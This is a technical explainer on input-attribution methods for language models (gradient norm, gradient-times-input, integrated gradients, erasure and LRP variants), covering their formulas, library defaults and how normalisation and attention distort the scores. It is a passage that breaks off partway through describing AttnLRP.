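# Gradient norm and gradient-times-input as explanations of a language model's next word, compared with integrated gradients and erasure

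## What does it mean to explain a predicted word by the words before it?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Input attribution methods explain one such prediction by giving each earlier word an attribution score, meant to measure how much that word mattered. Developers use the scores to work out why a model made a mistake, or whether it relies on something it shouldn't, such as a person's gender. Two of the methods, gradient norm and gradient-times-input, need little enough compute to run on almost any model. Integrated gradients and erasure need more, and the practical question is whether they give better explanations in return.

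*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) studies GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion learned numbers that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", the model predicted "barking". Most people asked to explain that prediction would point to "dog", and perhaps to "stop". It is harder to establish whether the model relied on the same words.

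### From prompt to prediction

GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, the same general design as later GPT models and Llama. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that these models work on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. The prompt here has six tokens, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a row in a large table. This row is the token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that marks the token's position.

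The rest is arithmetic on six vectors, one for each token, in a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so at any depth a vector is the token's original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each vector has from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

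A layer has two parts. The first is attention, and it is the only place where information moves from one position to another. An attention head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each of those vectors by a learned matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output of a head at position i is

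Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W, summed over all positions j up to i,

where a(i,j) is the attention weight, x(j) the vector at position j and W the learned matrix. Several heads run side by side in each layer. One of them might put most of its weight on "dog" when it is working at the position of "from", and so bring information about the animal to the end of the prompt.

The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function (one whose graph is not a straight line) to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The model normalises the vector before each part by subtracting the average of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other newer models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead.

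After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at "from" to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by a final matrix to get one logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

If the model had no attention, a case Elhage and colleagues consider, its prediction would depend on the current token alone. It could reflect which words tend to follow "from", but not the earlier word "dog". Any effect of "dog" on the prediction of "barking" therefore passes through attention heads, along a very large number of routes through the layers. These routes are hard to separate even though the logit, apart from a final normalisation, is a sum with a term for each attention head, a term for each feed-forward network and one for the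 embedding of "from". The terms correspond to parts of the model, and after a few layers each part works on vectors that already blend several words.

Attention weights do not avoid this problem, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. The weights describe one step in the middle of the computation, where the vector at the position of "dog" may already carry information from "stop". Attribution methods normally cover the whole path from the embeddings to the output.

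### What a gradient is

Hold the model fixed and treat the logit for "barking" as a function f of the six embeddings. The gradient of f is a list of slopes, one for every number in every embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the logit would change if that number went up slightly and everything else stayed put. Together the slopes give what mathematicians call a first-order approximation:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g · d

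Here x is the input, d is a change to it, and g is the gradient at x. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) introduces gradient-based scores with the same formula.

The approximation is reliable only for short steps. Take f(x) = x² at x = 3, where the value is 9 and the slope is 6. For a step of 0.1, the formula gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. For a step of −3, which takes x to zero, it gives 9 − 18 = −9, and the true value is 0. A transformer is far more complicated than a parabola, and much of the debate about gradient methods is about how long the step can be before the approximation becomes too inaccurate.

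Gradients are attractive because they take little computation. Backpropagation, the procedure already used to train neural networks, computes them by working backwards from the output. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for every token in the prompt.

### Where the four methods come from

Gradient norm scores a token by the length of the gradient for its embedding, so a token scores high if small changes to its embedding would change the output a lot. The idea began with images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked a photograph's pixels by the size of their gradients, reasoning that the pixels with the largest gradients need to change least to affect the score most. For colour images, they used the largest gradient among each pixel's channels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues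 (2015) applied the method to language models, including one that generated sentences word by word, and plotted the absolute gradient for each dimension of each embedding. Taking the length of the whole gradient vector later became the common way to get a single score per token.

Gradient-times-input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, and it can be positive or negative. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) arrived at it in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, while looking for the most telling sentences in film reviews. Backpropagation gave them slopes for a word's embedding, but they wanted a slope for the word as an entry in the dictionary. Carrying the calculation one step further back produces this dot product. They applied it to a measure of the model's error and dropped the sign. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black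 Box*, gave what is now the usual interpretation, that the product is a first-order estimate of how much the output would drop if the input went to zero. Going to zero is a large change, so the estimate can be inaccurate. For the parabola above, gradient-times-input gives 18, twice the true drop of 9.

Erasure removes the token and runs the model again instead of estimating the effect. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set words, single embedding dimensions and hidden units to zero and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. Computer vision researchers had earlier slid grey patches over images for the same purpose.

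*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline (an input that stands for missing information, often all zeros) to the real input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the real input and the baseline. It is meant to address saturation. If the output levels off before the path reaches the real input, the gradient there is close to zero, even if the input contributed a lot to the output.

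### What one number per word leaves out

All four methods give one score to each of the six tokens in the prompt. Bastings and Filippova favour such scores but concede that these are explanations only in a very narrow sense. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, distinguishes what the model used from how the model processed it. A high score for "dog" doesn't identify the attention head that carried the information to the end of the prompt, or show whether the model has anything like a general rule connecting animals with their noises. Finding that out requires other techniques that trace the computation through the model's internal parts.

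The scores also miss combinations. Suppose "stop" and "dog" raise the logit for "barking" only when both are present. Any method that gives each token one number has to split the credit between them, and the split won't show that the effect depends on having both words. Ideally, the scores of any group of inputs would add up to the change in output from removing that group. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and erasure meet this condition for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all three give identical scores. We should therefore expect them to disagree on a real language model, and disagreement alone doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

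### Sensitivity and contribution

The question "How much did this word matter?" is ambiguous. It can refer to sensitivity, which is whether a small change to the word's embedding would change the prediction, or to contribution, which is how much the word as it stands added to the prediction. Bastings and Filippova recommend distinguishing the two, though they call contribution "saliency", a word that other authors use for the size of the gradient.

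Ancona and colleagues have an example with money that makes the difference obvious. A model predicts total capital in ten years from two investments:

capital = 1.05 × first + 10 × second

The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second contributes 10,000. The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution even though the second ranks higher by sensitivity, and both rankings are right.

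Gradient norm measures how sensitive a prediction is to each word, while the other three methods are meant to measure how much each word contributed to it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the problem with using sensitivity to measure contribution. In a regression example, three of the inputs had linear effects, and the plain gradient was close to 1 for all three in case after case. That is the correct slope, but it doesn't show how much each input added to a particular prediction.

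Something similar can happen with sentences. Li, Chen and colleagues looked at "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" in a simple recurrent network, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The slopes were large for the second half of the sentence and small for "I hate the movie". Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" as positive when given that half alone. The first half must therefore have made the classification negative, despite its small slopes. This is one sentence in a type of network that transformers have since replaced, so it shows that a word's slope and its influence can differ, but not how often they do.

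The investment example makes contribution look somewhat simpler than it is for words. Money has a natural zero, and two thousand dollars is twice one thousand. A word like "dog" can't be doubled and has no obvious zero. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. A contribution is therefore always relative to what counts as the cause being absent, and for words someone has to choose what that is.

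### Faithfulness and plausibility

The six scores a method produces can be good in two ways. They are plausible if people find them convincing as an explanation, and faithful if they accurately reflect how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

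An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon notice that highlighted content words go with correct answers, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show which words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg also think tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings wouldn't need the explanation.

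Yin and Neubig found that gradient-times-input often gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which is "from" in the "barking" prompt. This score may be faithful to the model even though a reader might expect "dog" to score highest, because "from" rules out "bark", "barks" and every other verb form without "-ing". The score reflects why the model predicted "barking" rather than any other word, while the reader may only want to know why it predicted "barking" rather than another verb that fits the grammar. Yin and Neubig therefore compare "barking" with a specific alternative such as "crying".

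Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

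## How are gradient norm and gradient-times-input computed?

Both scores come from the same calculation and differ only in its last step. To explain why GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking":

1. Run the model forward on the prompt and keep the intermediate results.
2. Choose one number in the output to explain, for example the logit for "barking".
3. Run backpropagation from that number to the six embeddings. Each token now has a gradient vector, with one slope for every entry of its embedding.
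4. Reduce each gradient vector to a single score.

The second step is necessary because the gradient is computed for a single number, while the model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Explaining an output of several tokens takes one backward pass per token.

The third step gives the same result as multiplying the slopes of the model's operations along each route from the output to an embedding and then adding up the products, but backpropagation does this without computing each route separately.

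The calculation stops at the embeddings because a token is only a row number in the embedding table. Row numbers have no gradient because they don't vary continuously, and there is no row between 500 and 501. Captum's *FAQ*, part of the documentation for Meta's attribution library, therefore advises users to take gradients at the embeddings. If a word appears twice in the prompt, both copies come from the same row, but each position needs its own gradient because the gradient for the row would combine the two.

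The fourth step discards a lot of information. The documentation of Inseq, a library for explaining models that generate text, includes an English-to-French translation with 13 source tokens, 12 output tokens and embeddings of 512 entries. The gradients form an array of 13 × 12 × 512 = 79,872 slopes, which the library reduces to 156 scores, one for each pair of source and output tokens, before displaying them.

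### The formulas

In this section, f is the chosen output, x(i) is the embedding of token i, and g(i) is the gradient of f with respect to x(i). The subscript k indexes the entries of these vectors.

- L1 norm: Σ |g(i,k)|
- L2 norm: √( Σ g(i,k)² )
- Squared L2 norm: Σ g(i,k)²
- Gradient-times-input: Σ g(i,k) · x(i,k)

The first three are all versions of gradient norm, and researchers use different ones. Yin and Neubig use the L1 norm, while Bastings and Filippova use the L2 norm. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tried the L1 and squared L2 norms and reported whichever did better.

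The L2 norm and its square always put tokens in the same order, but the L1 norm can give a different one. For example, a gradient of (3, 0) has L1 and L2 norms of 3, while (2, 2) has an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of about 2.8. Compared with the L2 norm, the L1 norm ranks tokens higher when their gradients are spread over many entries instead of concentrated in a few.

### What the numbers mean

A small change d to one token's embedding changes the output by about g · d, to first order. If d has a fixed L2 length, say 0.01, the output changes most when d points the same way as the gradient g, and the change is then about 0.01 times the gradient's L2 norm. If instead each entry of the embedding can move by up to 0.01 in either direction, the largest change is about 0.01 times the gradient's L1 norm.

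Either way, the norm measures the most that a small nudge to this embedding could raise the output, to first order. The opposite nudge would lower it by the same amount, so the norm has no sign and can't show whether "dog" made "barking" more or less likely. This is one reason Yin and Neubig left it out when they tested explanations on people. The norm also doesn't describe what would happen if another word replaced "dog", because the nudge with the largest effect generally doesn't lead to another word's embedding.

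Gradient-times-input is also a slope. If we multiply the token's embedding by (1 + t) and leave everything else alone, the slope of the output with respect to t, at t = 0, is g · x by the chain rule. A score of 2 therefore means that lengthening the embedding by 1% raises the output by about 0.02, and a score of −2 means that it lowers the output by about 0.02.

This slope is exact. Error can arise only when we use it to estimate the effect of a −100% change, which takes the input to zero. In a linear model there is no error, because a coefficient times its input is the input's whole contribution, as it was for the two investments in the earlier example. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* use the linear case to motivate the method.

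The dot product can also be written as

g · x = (L2 norm of g) × (L2 norm of x) × cos(angle between them)

If two tokens have the same gradient, and it makes the same angle with both embeddings, gradient-times-input gives the larger score to the token with the longer embedding. If a token's gradient is at right angles to its embedding, the score is zero, even when the gradient is large and the model is therefore very sensitive to that token.

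Both scores explain the logit's derivatives rather than its value, and they needn't add up to the logit. Arras and colleagues contrast gradient methods like these with methods that pass the logit's value back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the tokens so that the shares add up to the logit.

### An example with three tokens

Take three tokens with embeddings of only two entries each:

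| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Squared L2 norm | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −1) | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.06 | 4.25 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.1, 0.2) | (3, 3) | 6 | 4.24 | 18 | 0.9 |
| C | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | −2 |

For token A, gradient-times-input is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5.

All three norms rank the tokens B, A, C, and gradient-times-input happens to give the same order when sorted from highest to lowest. Sorting by its absolute value instead gives C, B, A. C comes first because, although its gradient is the smallest, its embedding is more than six times as long as B's and points in exactly the opposite direction to its gradient.

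A modest change to the example would make the norms and the signed scores rank the tokens differently. If B's embedding were half as long, at (0.05, 0.1), and its gradient stayed the same, its gradient-times-input would fall to 0.45. A would then rank first by gradient-times-input, but B would still rank first by every norm.

The choice of norm also affects how far apart the tokens' scores are. If we rescale each column to add up to 1, as some software does, B gets 57% under the L1 norm, 55% under L2 and 74% under squared L2. A heat map of the squared norm would make B look far more dominant, although the gradients are the same.

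### Keeping or dropping the sign

A signed ranking runs from the tokens that raise the target's score most to those that lower it most, while an absolute ranking orders tokens by the size of their effect in either direction. C is the worst candidate in the table for someone asking what supported "barking", but it may be the best for someone asking which token to look at first.

Signed and absolute scores are both reasonable, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, observe that most of the literature doesn't separate positive from negative contributions, and that often the only way to find out which scores a paper used is to read its code. They tested signed and absolute versions as separate methods. It makes sense to store signed scores, because they can usually be made absolute later, while discarded signs can't be recovered.

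The order of summing and taking absolute values also matters. For token A, the two products in the dot product are 1 and −0.5. Summing them and then taking the absolute value gives 0.5, while taking the absolute values first gives 1.5. The second result is not the size of any slope along the embedding, because the positive and negative products no longer cancel.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

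The choice of output in step 2 looks like a technicality, but it can reorder the tokens. Let z(v) be the logit of vocabulary token v, p(v) its probability, and t the target. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p(t) = z(t) − log Σ exp(z(v))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The gradient of log S, for any S, is the gradient of S divided by S. Here the gradient of each term exp(z(v)) is exp(z(v)) times the gradient of z(v), and exp(z(v)) divided by the whole sum is just p(v). So

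gradient of log p(t) = gradient of z(t) − Σ p(v) × gradient of z(v)

The log-probability's gradient is the target's logit gradient minus an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. The target is part of that average. Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can rearrange the formula to

gradient of log p(t) = Σ p(v) × (gradient of z(t) − gradient of z(v)), over all v other than t

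The remaining weights add up to 1 − p(t), so both they and the gradient shrink towards zero as p(t) approaches 1. A high p(t) alone can therefore give every token in the prompt a tiny score.

Suppose that "barking" and "crying" are the only two words in the vocabulary, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that each embedding has only one entry. Both logits have a slope of 3 with respect to the embedding of "from". For "dog", the slope is 1 for "barking" and −1 for "crying". If we explain the logit of "barking", "from" gets a gradient of 3 and "dog" gets 1. If we explain the log-probability, "from" gets 3 − (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3) = 0, and "dog" gets 1 − (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1) = 0.2. The order flips because "from" raises both logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a real vocabulary, the gradient for "from" would not be zero, since "from" also makes words such as "bark" less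 likely. If the probability of "barking" were 0.99, the gradient for "dog" would fall from 0.2 to 0.02.

The gradient of the probability is p(t) times the gradient of the log-probability. For a single prediction, p(t) is the same positive number for every token, so both gradients rank the tokens the same way. The choice between them matters when comparing or adding scores across predictions. The probability's gradient also becomes small when the target is very unlikely, while the log-probability's gradient may not.

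Inseq's tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* justifies the library's use of probability partly by claiming that going from logits to probabilities doesn't affect the scores. The two-word example shows that it can. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 doesn't fix this, because it removes the common factor p(t) and hides the fading but doesn't put back the average that the softmax subtracted.

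The log-probability seems the better choice for explaining why the model gave one word a higher probability than others, because a logit can rise without the word becoming any more likely. The logit's advantage is that the softmax doesn't shrink its gradient when the model is confident. A study should report which one it uses.

### Position vectors

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so "the input" in gradient-times-input could mean the embedding alone or the sum of the two. Gradient norm is the same in both cases, since a small change to the embedding changes the sum by the same amount. But using the sum in gradient-times-input adds the dot product of the gradient and the position vector to the score.

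If token A's position vector were (0, 1), for example, the sum would be (0.5, 0), and the score would rise from 0.5 to 1. Half of the score would then reflect the token's position in the prompt. Inseq attaches its gradient methods to the model's embedding layer, which in GPT-2 comes before the addition, so the score doesn't include the position vector. Using the embedding alone is also the natural choice for a question about words. The choice doesn't arise for Llama models, because they bring in position inside the attention heads instead of adding a position vector.

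Some models also multiply all embeddings by a constant before the first layer. Gradient-times-input is the same whether it is measured before or after this multiplication, because measuring afterward makes the embedding larger and the gradient smaller by the same factor. Measuring afterward also makes every gradient norm smaller by that factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

### Words split into pieces

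Longer or rarer words are often split into several tokens, but readers usually want one score per word. Gradient-times-input scores can be added across a word's tokens, and the sum is the output's slope when all the tokens' embeddings lengthen in the same proportion. L1 norms and squared L2 norms can also be added, which Arras and colleagues count as an advantage of both. Adding unsquared L2 norms gives too large a total. For example, if two tokens' gradients have L2 norms of 3 and 4, the concatenated gradient has a norm of 5, not 7.

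Summing favours words with many pieces, which may reflect their influence or only how the tokenizer split them. Averaging removes this advantage but lowers the score of a word in which only one piece mattered. By default, Inseq's merging function keeps the score with the largest absolute value, along with its sign. Scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7, whereas summing would give −0.3 and averaging −0.1. Interpreto, another attribution library, averages by default and offers the sum, the maximum, the minimum and a signed maximum as alternatives.

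### What the libraries do by default

Most people who use these scores rely on a library and its choices about how to compute them. The table lists the defaults for gradient norm and gradient-times-input in Inseq and Captum.

| Library and method | Output explained | Reduction to one score per token | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseq, gradient | Probability | L2 norm, rescaled to add up to 1 | Lost |
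| Inseq, gradient-times-input | Probability | L2 norm of the products, rescaled to add up to 1 | Lost |
| Captum, `Saliency` | User's choice | None: absolute slope for each entry | Lost |
| Captum, `InputXGradient` | User's choice | None: product for each entry | Kept |
| Captum, `LLMGradientAttribution` with gradient-times-activation | Log-probability | Sum of the products | Kept |

The second row is the most likely to confuse users. Inseq correctly multiplies each entry of the embedding by its slope, but then takes the L2 norm of the products instead of their sum. For the three tokens in the earlier example, this gives 1.12 for A, 0.67 for B and 1.41 for C, or 0.35, 0.21 and 0.44 after rescaling. The resulting order, C, A, B, matches neither the signed nor the absolute ranking by the dot product. Users who want gradient-times-input as the literature defines it have to replace the default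 with a sum.

Captum's general-purpose methods leave the user to combine each token's values into a single score. Summing the output of `Saliency` gives the L1 norm of the gradient, because `Saliency` returns absolute values by default. With that setting off, the values keep their signs and their sum isn't a norm, so a gradient of (3, −3) would score zero. Summing the output of `InputXGradient` gives the usual dot product.

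Captum's class for language models, `LLMGradientAttribution`, does the addition automatically. "Activation" in its method's name refers to the output of whichever layer the user selects, so selecting the embedding layer gives ordinary gradient-times-input. The class doesn't accept plain `Saliency`, so users have to compute gradient norms separately.

For a response of several tokens, Captum explains each token in turn and adds the scores together. It can add them because the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Captum reports scores only for the prompt, so when it explains the fifth token of a response, it discards the scores of the first four, even though they were also part of the model's input. Gradient-times-input often gives its highest score to the token just before the prediction, so the discarded scores can include the highest one.

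## What do the two gradient scores assume about a transformer?

Both gradient scores approximate the model as linear near the real input, but the approximation has to hold over very different distances. Gradient norm describes tiny changes to an embedding, over which any smooth function is close to linear. If we read gradient-times-input as a word's contribution, we assume the approximation holds all the way from the word's embedding to zero.

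It does hold that far in a linear model, such as the one for the two investments. In general, such a model has the form

f(x) = Σ w(i) · x(i) + b

where w(i) is a fixed vector of weights for token i and b is a constant. Token i's score is w(i) · x(i), which is exactly what the output loses when x(i) goes to zero, and the scores add up to f(x) − b. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, point to the same match in linear networks as the reason to hope that a single backward pass could stand in for erasure.

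A transformer isn't linear, but we can check its parts one at a time. For each part, the sum of gradient-times-input over all its inputs is the rate at which the output changes as we scale all those inputs by the same factor. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions uses this relation.

| Part of the model | Output when all inputs double | Total gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer without a constant term | Doubles | Equal to the output |
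| Product of two inputs | Quadruples | Twice the output |
| Normalisation | Stays the same | Zero |

Gradient-times-input gave 18 for a true drop of 9 on the earlier parabola because the parabola is a product, x times x. A transformer contains all three kinds of component.

A correct total doesn't guarantee correct individual scores. For example, the function max(0, x − y) doubles when its inputs double. At x = 3 and y = 2 its value is 1, and the gradient-times-input scores are 3 and −2, which add up to 1 as they should. But setting x to zero lowers the output by only 1, even though x's score is 3.

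### What normalisation does to the total

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how gradient-times-input changes as it passes backwards through LayerNorm, the normalisation that GPT-2 uses. They found that

total before LayerNorm = ε / (ε + variance) × total after LayerNorm

where "before" and "after" refer to the order of the forward pass, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the factor is about 0.00001. With a variance of 0.01 it is still only about 0.001. Almost nothing gets through.

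The formula follows from a short calculation. Subtracting the average is a linear step and doesn't affect the total, so let x be a vector whose average is already zero, and v its variance. If we multiply x by c, the normalised vector is

y(c) = c · x / √(ε + c² · v)

and its slope with respect to c, at c = 1, is y × ε / (ε + v). In language models, LayerNorm treats each token's vector separately, so the same factor applies to every token's score and not only to the total.

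This also follows from geometry, because normalisation gives the same output for a vector and a longer copy of it if ε is ignored. The output is therefore constant along the line from zero through the input, so its slope in that direction is zero and the gradient is at right angles to the input. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), a study of how networks train, derives the same right angle for normalisation in general when ε is negligible.

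For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Llama's normalisation differs from this only by a constant factor and ε. If the output f is the first entry, 0.6, its gradient with respect to the original vector is (0.128, −0.096), and the dot product of the gradient and the vector is 3 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = 0. But f does depend on the vector, since with a tiny ε in place, setting the vector to zero would take f from 0.6 to 0. Nearly all of that drop happens when the vector is very close to zero, which makes this an extreme case of saturation.

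### What attention does to the total

An attention head computes its weights from the same vectors that it averages. It takes dot products of pairs of transformed vectors as matching scores, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. Lengthening the inputs therefore lengthens the vectors in the average and also shifts the weights towards the tokens with the highest matching scores.

Ali and colleagues express the second effect as a covariance:

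total before the head = total after the head + 2 Σ Cov(q, x) · g

The sum runs over the head's output positions. At each position, q stands for the matching scores, x for the vectors being averaged, and g for the gradient with respect to the head's output. The covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. For a given entry of the vectors, it is positive if tokens with high matching scores also tend to have high values in that entry.

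Their proof assumes that the matching scores and the vectors both average to zero. A scaling argument gives the same formula without that assumption, if the head has no constant terms. Making every input c times as long makes every matching score c² times as large. The slope of c² at c = 1 is 2, which gives the 2 in the formula.

Suppose a head reads two tokens with matching scores of 0 and 1.10, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If one entry of their vectors is 2 for the first token and 6 for the second, the head outputs 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5. The covariance is about 0.82, so the total gradient-times-input for this output is about 6.65 instead of 5. If the two values were swapped, the covariance would be negative and the total would be too small. Ali and colleagues note that the covariance is unlikely to be zero in practice, because the matching scores are computed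 from the vectors. Some heads will therefore have too much influence on the explanation and others too little.

### Where the normalisation sits

Ali and colleagues prove these results for single components. The implications for a whole model depend on its design, and the consequences below follow from the algebra, not from an experiment.

BERT, an older Google model that uses the text on both sides of a word, adds three vectors for each token: the word's embedding, a position vector, and a vector that marks which of two texts the token belongs to. It then normalises the sum before the first layer, so the dot product of the gradient with the sum is close to zero for every token. The word's embedding alone can still have a sizeable score, but the scores of the other two vectors must then together nearly cancel it.

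In the numerical example, suppose that (3, 4) is the sum of a word embedding (1, 2) and other vectors that add up to (2, 2). The embedding's score is 0.128 − 2 × 0.096 = −0.064, and the other vectors get +0.064, so the word's negative score is equal and opposite to the credit given to its position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove a related result for methods that pass the output's value back through the network. If a model adds position vectors at the input, completeness fails when the explanation leaves out the position vectors' share.

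GPT-2 and Llama are different because they normalise only a copy of each vector, while the original continues along the residual stream. Lengthening an embedding therefore has an effect, because it makes the embedding larger relative to what the layers add. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) identifies the residual stream as the reason full transformers aren't automatically unaffected by the scale of their input. In a model trained on a task about three-dimensional shapes, the attention outputs were longer than the vectors already in the stream, which reduced the effect of scale.

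Llama adds nothing to the embeddings before the first normalisation, so making the embedding of "dog" slightly longer doesn't change the output of the first attention layer, apart from the effect of ε. The information that this layer carries directly from "dog" to the position of "from" therefore adds nothing to the gradient-times-input of "dog". Only routes that start along the residual stream at the position of "dog" contribute to this score.

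Even along those routes, the score measures something other than the word's presence. If a layer adds (2, 2) to an embedding of (1, 2) and a later layer normalises the sum, the arithmetic is the same as for BERT, so the embedding scores −0.064 and the layer's addition scores +0.064. The embedding's score is near zero when the additions are either much longer or much shorter than the embedding. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to the word's embedding, so lengthening the embedding changes the mix that goes into the first normalisation.

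### Why the gradient norm doesn't vanish

The gradient norm does not have this problem with normalisation, because a gradient can be perpendicular to the input and still have a large norm. In the example, the gradient (0.128, −0.096) has an L2 norm of 0.16, although its dot product with the input is zero.

*Observable Propagation* (2023), which traces features backwards through transformers, gives the general form of the backward step through LayerNorm. The step removes the gradient's average and the part that points along the centred input, then divides the rest by the length of the centred input (apart from constant factors). Removing two directions out of hundreds usually makes little difference. If the gradient points in a random direction and has 768 entries, as in the smaller BERT model, the removal shortens it by about 0.1%.

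The division matters more. If we double the vector in the example to (6, 8), the normalised vector stays the same but the gradient norm halves to 0.08. In a model like BERT, a token can therefore get a high gradient norm partly because the vector going into the first normalisation is short. The norm still measures sensitivity correctly, since a nudge of fixed size turns a short vector further than a long one. But this effect of length is a reason for caution when using the norm to compare the importance of two words.

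### The repair

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the factor by which LayerNorm divides as constants during the backward pass, then compute ordinary gradient-times-input. The forward pass and the prediction don't change. In PyTorch, the software that most researchers use, `detach()` keeps a number's value but stops the gradient from flowing through it.

With these constants, both parts behave like linear layers. In the normalisation example, f is now the first entry divided by a fixed 5, so the gradient is (0.2, 0). The total is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which equals f. The embedding (1, 2) gets 0.2 and the added vector (2, 2) gets 0.4. In the attention example, the two tokens get 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, which add up to the head's output of 5.

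The feed-forward networks in current models need a similar change. GPT-2's nonlinear function, GELU, multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number. Holding the factor constant makes this step linear as well. Ali and colleagues did not make this change, according to Arras and colleagues, but later versions include it.

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) tested how completely such changes account for a prediction. Golden gave Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", held all the nonlinear factors constant, multiplied the gradients by the embeddings and added up the results. The sum matched the vector from which each model predicts the next token, with a relative error of about one in a million, but the ordinary gradients didn't reproduce that vector.

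In models with constant terms in their layers, such as GPT-2, the scores won't add up exactly to the logit, because part of the output comes from the constants and belongs to no token. Arras and colleagues suggest temporarily setting the constants to zero to check that the software works, since the scores should then add up exactly.

### Relevance propagation and AttnLRP

The repaired score is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method researchers first developed for image classifiers. LRP starts with the logit and works backwards, dividing each number's share among the inputs that produced it. If two inputs add 1 and 3 to a sum of 4, and the sum has a share of 8, the inputs get 2 and 6.

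Gradient-times-input makes the same division in a linear layer. If a sum of 4 has a share of 8, the gradient at the sum is 2. Each input's gradient is its weight times 2, so multiplying that gradient by the input gives twice what the input added to the sum, which is again 2 and 6. Arras and colleagues prove this equivalence for every rule that the transformer versions need. The gradient form avoids dividing by sums that might be close to zero. It is also faster. For the variant described next, it took a little over half as long as the existing software on the smaller BERT model, and about 63% as long on a Llama model with a billion parameters.

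Treating attention weights as constants has an obvious cost. Suppose that "stop" adds nothing to a head's output directly but changes the vector at "from" in a way that makes the head attend to "dog". The repaired score gives "stop" no credit for this. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let credit flow through the attention weights too, while keeping the constant factor in normalisation. Their method differs in two places:

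- **Products.** When the model multiplies an attention weight by a vector entry, each gets half of the product's share. Ordinary gradient-times-input would give each the whole share and so count it twice.
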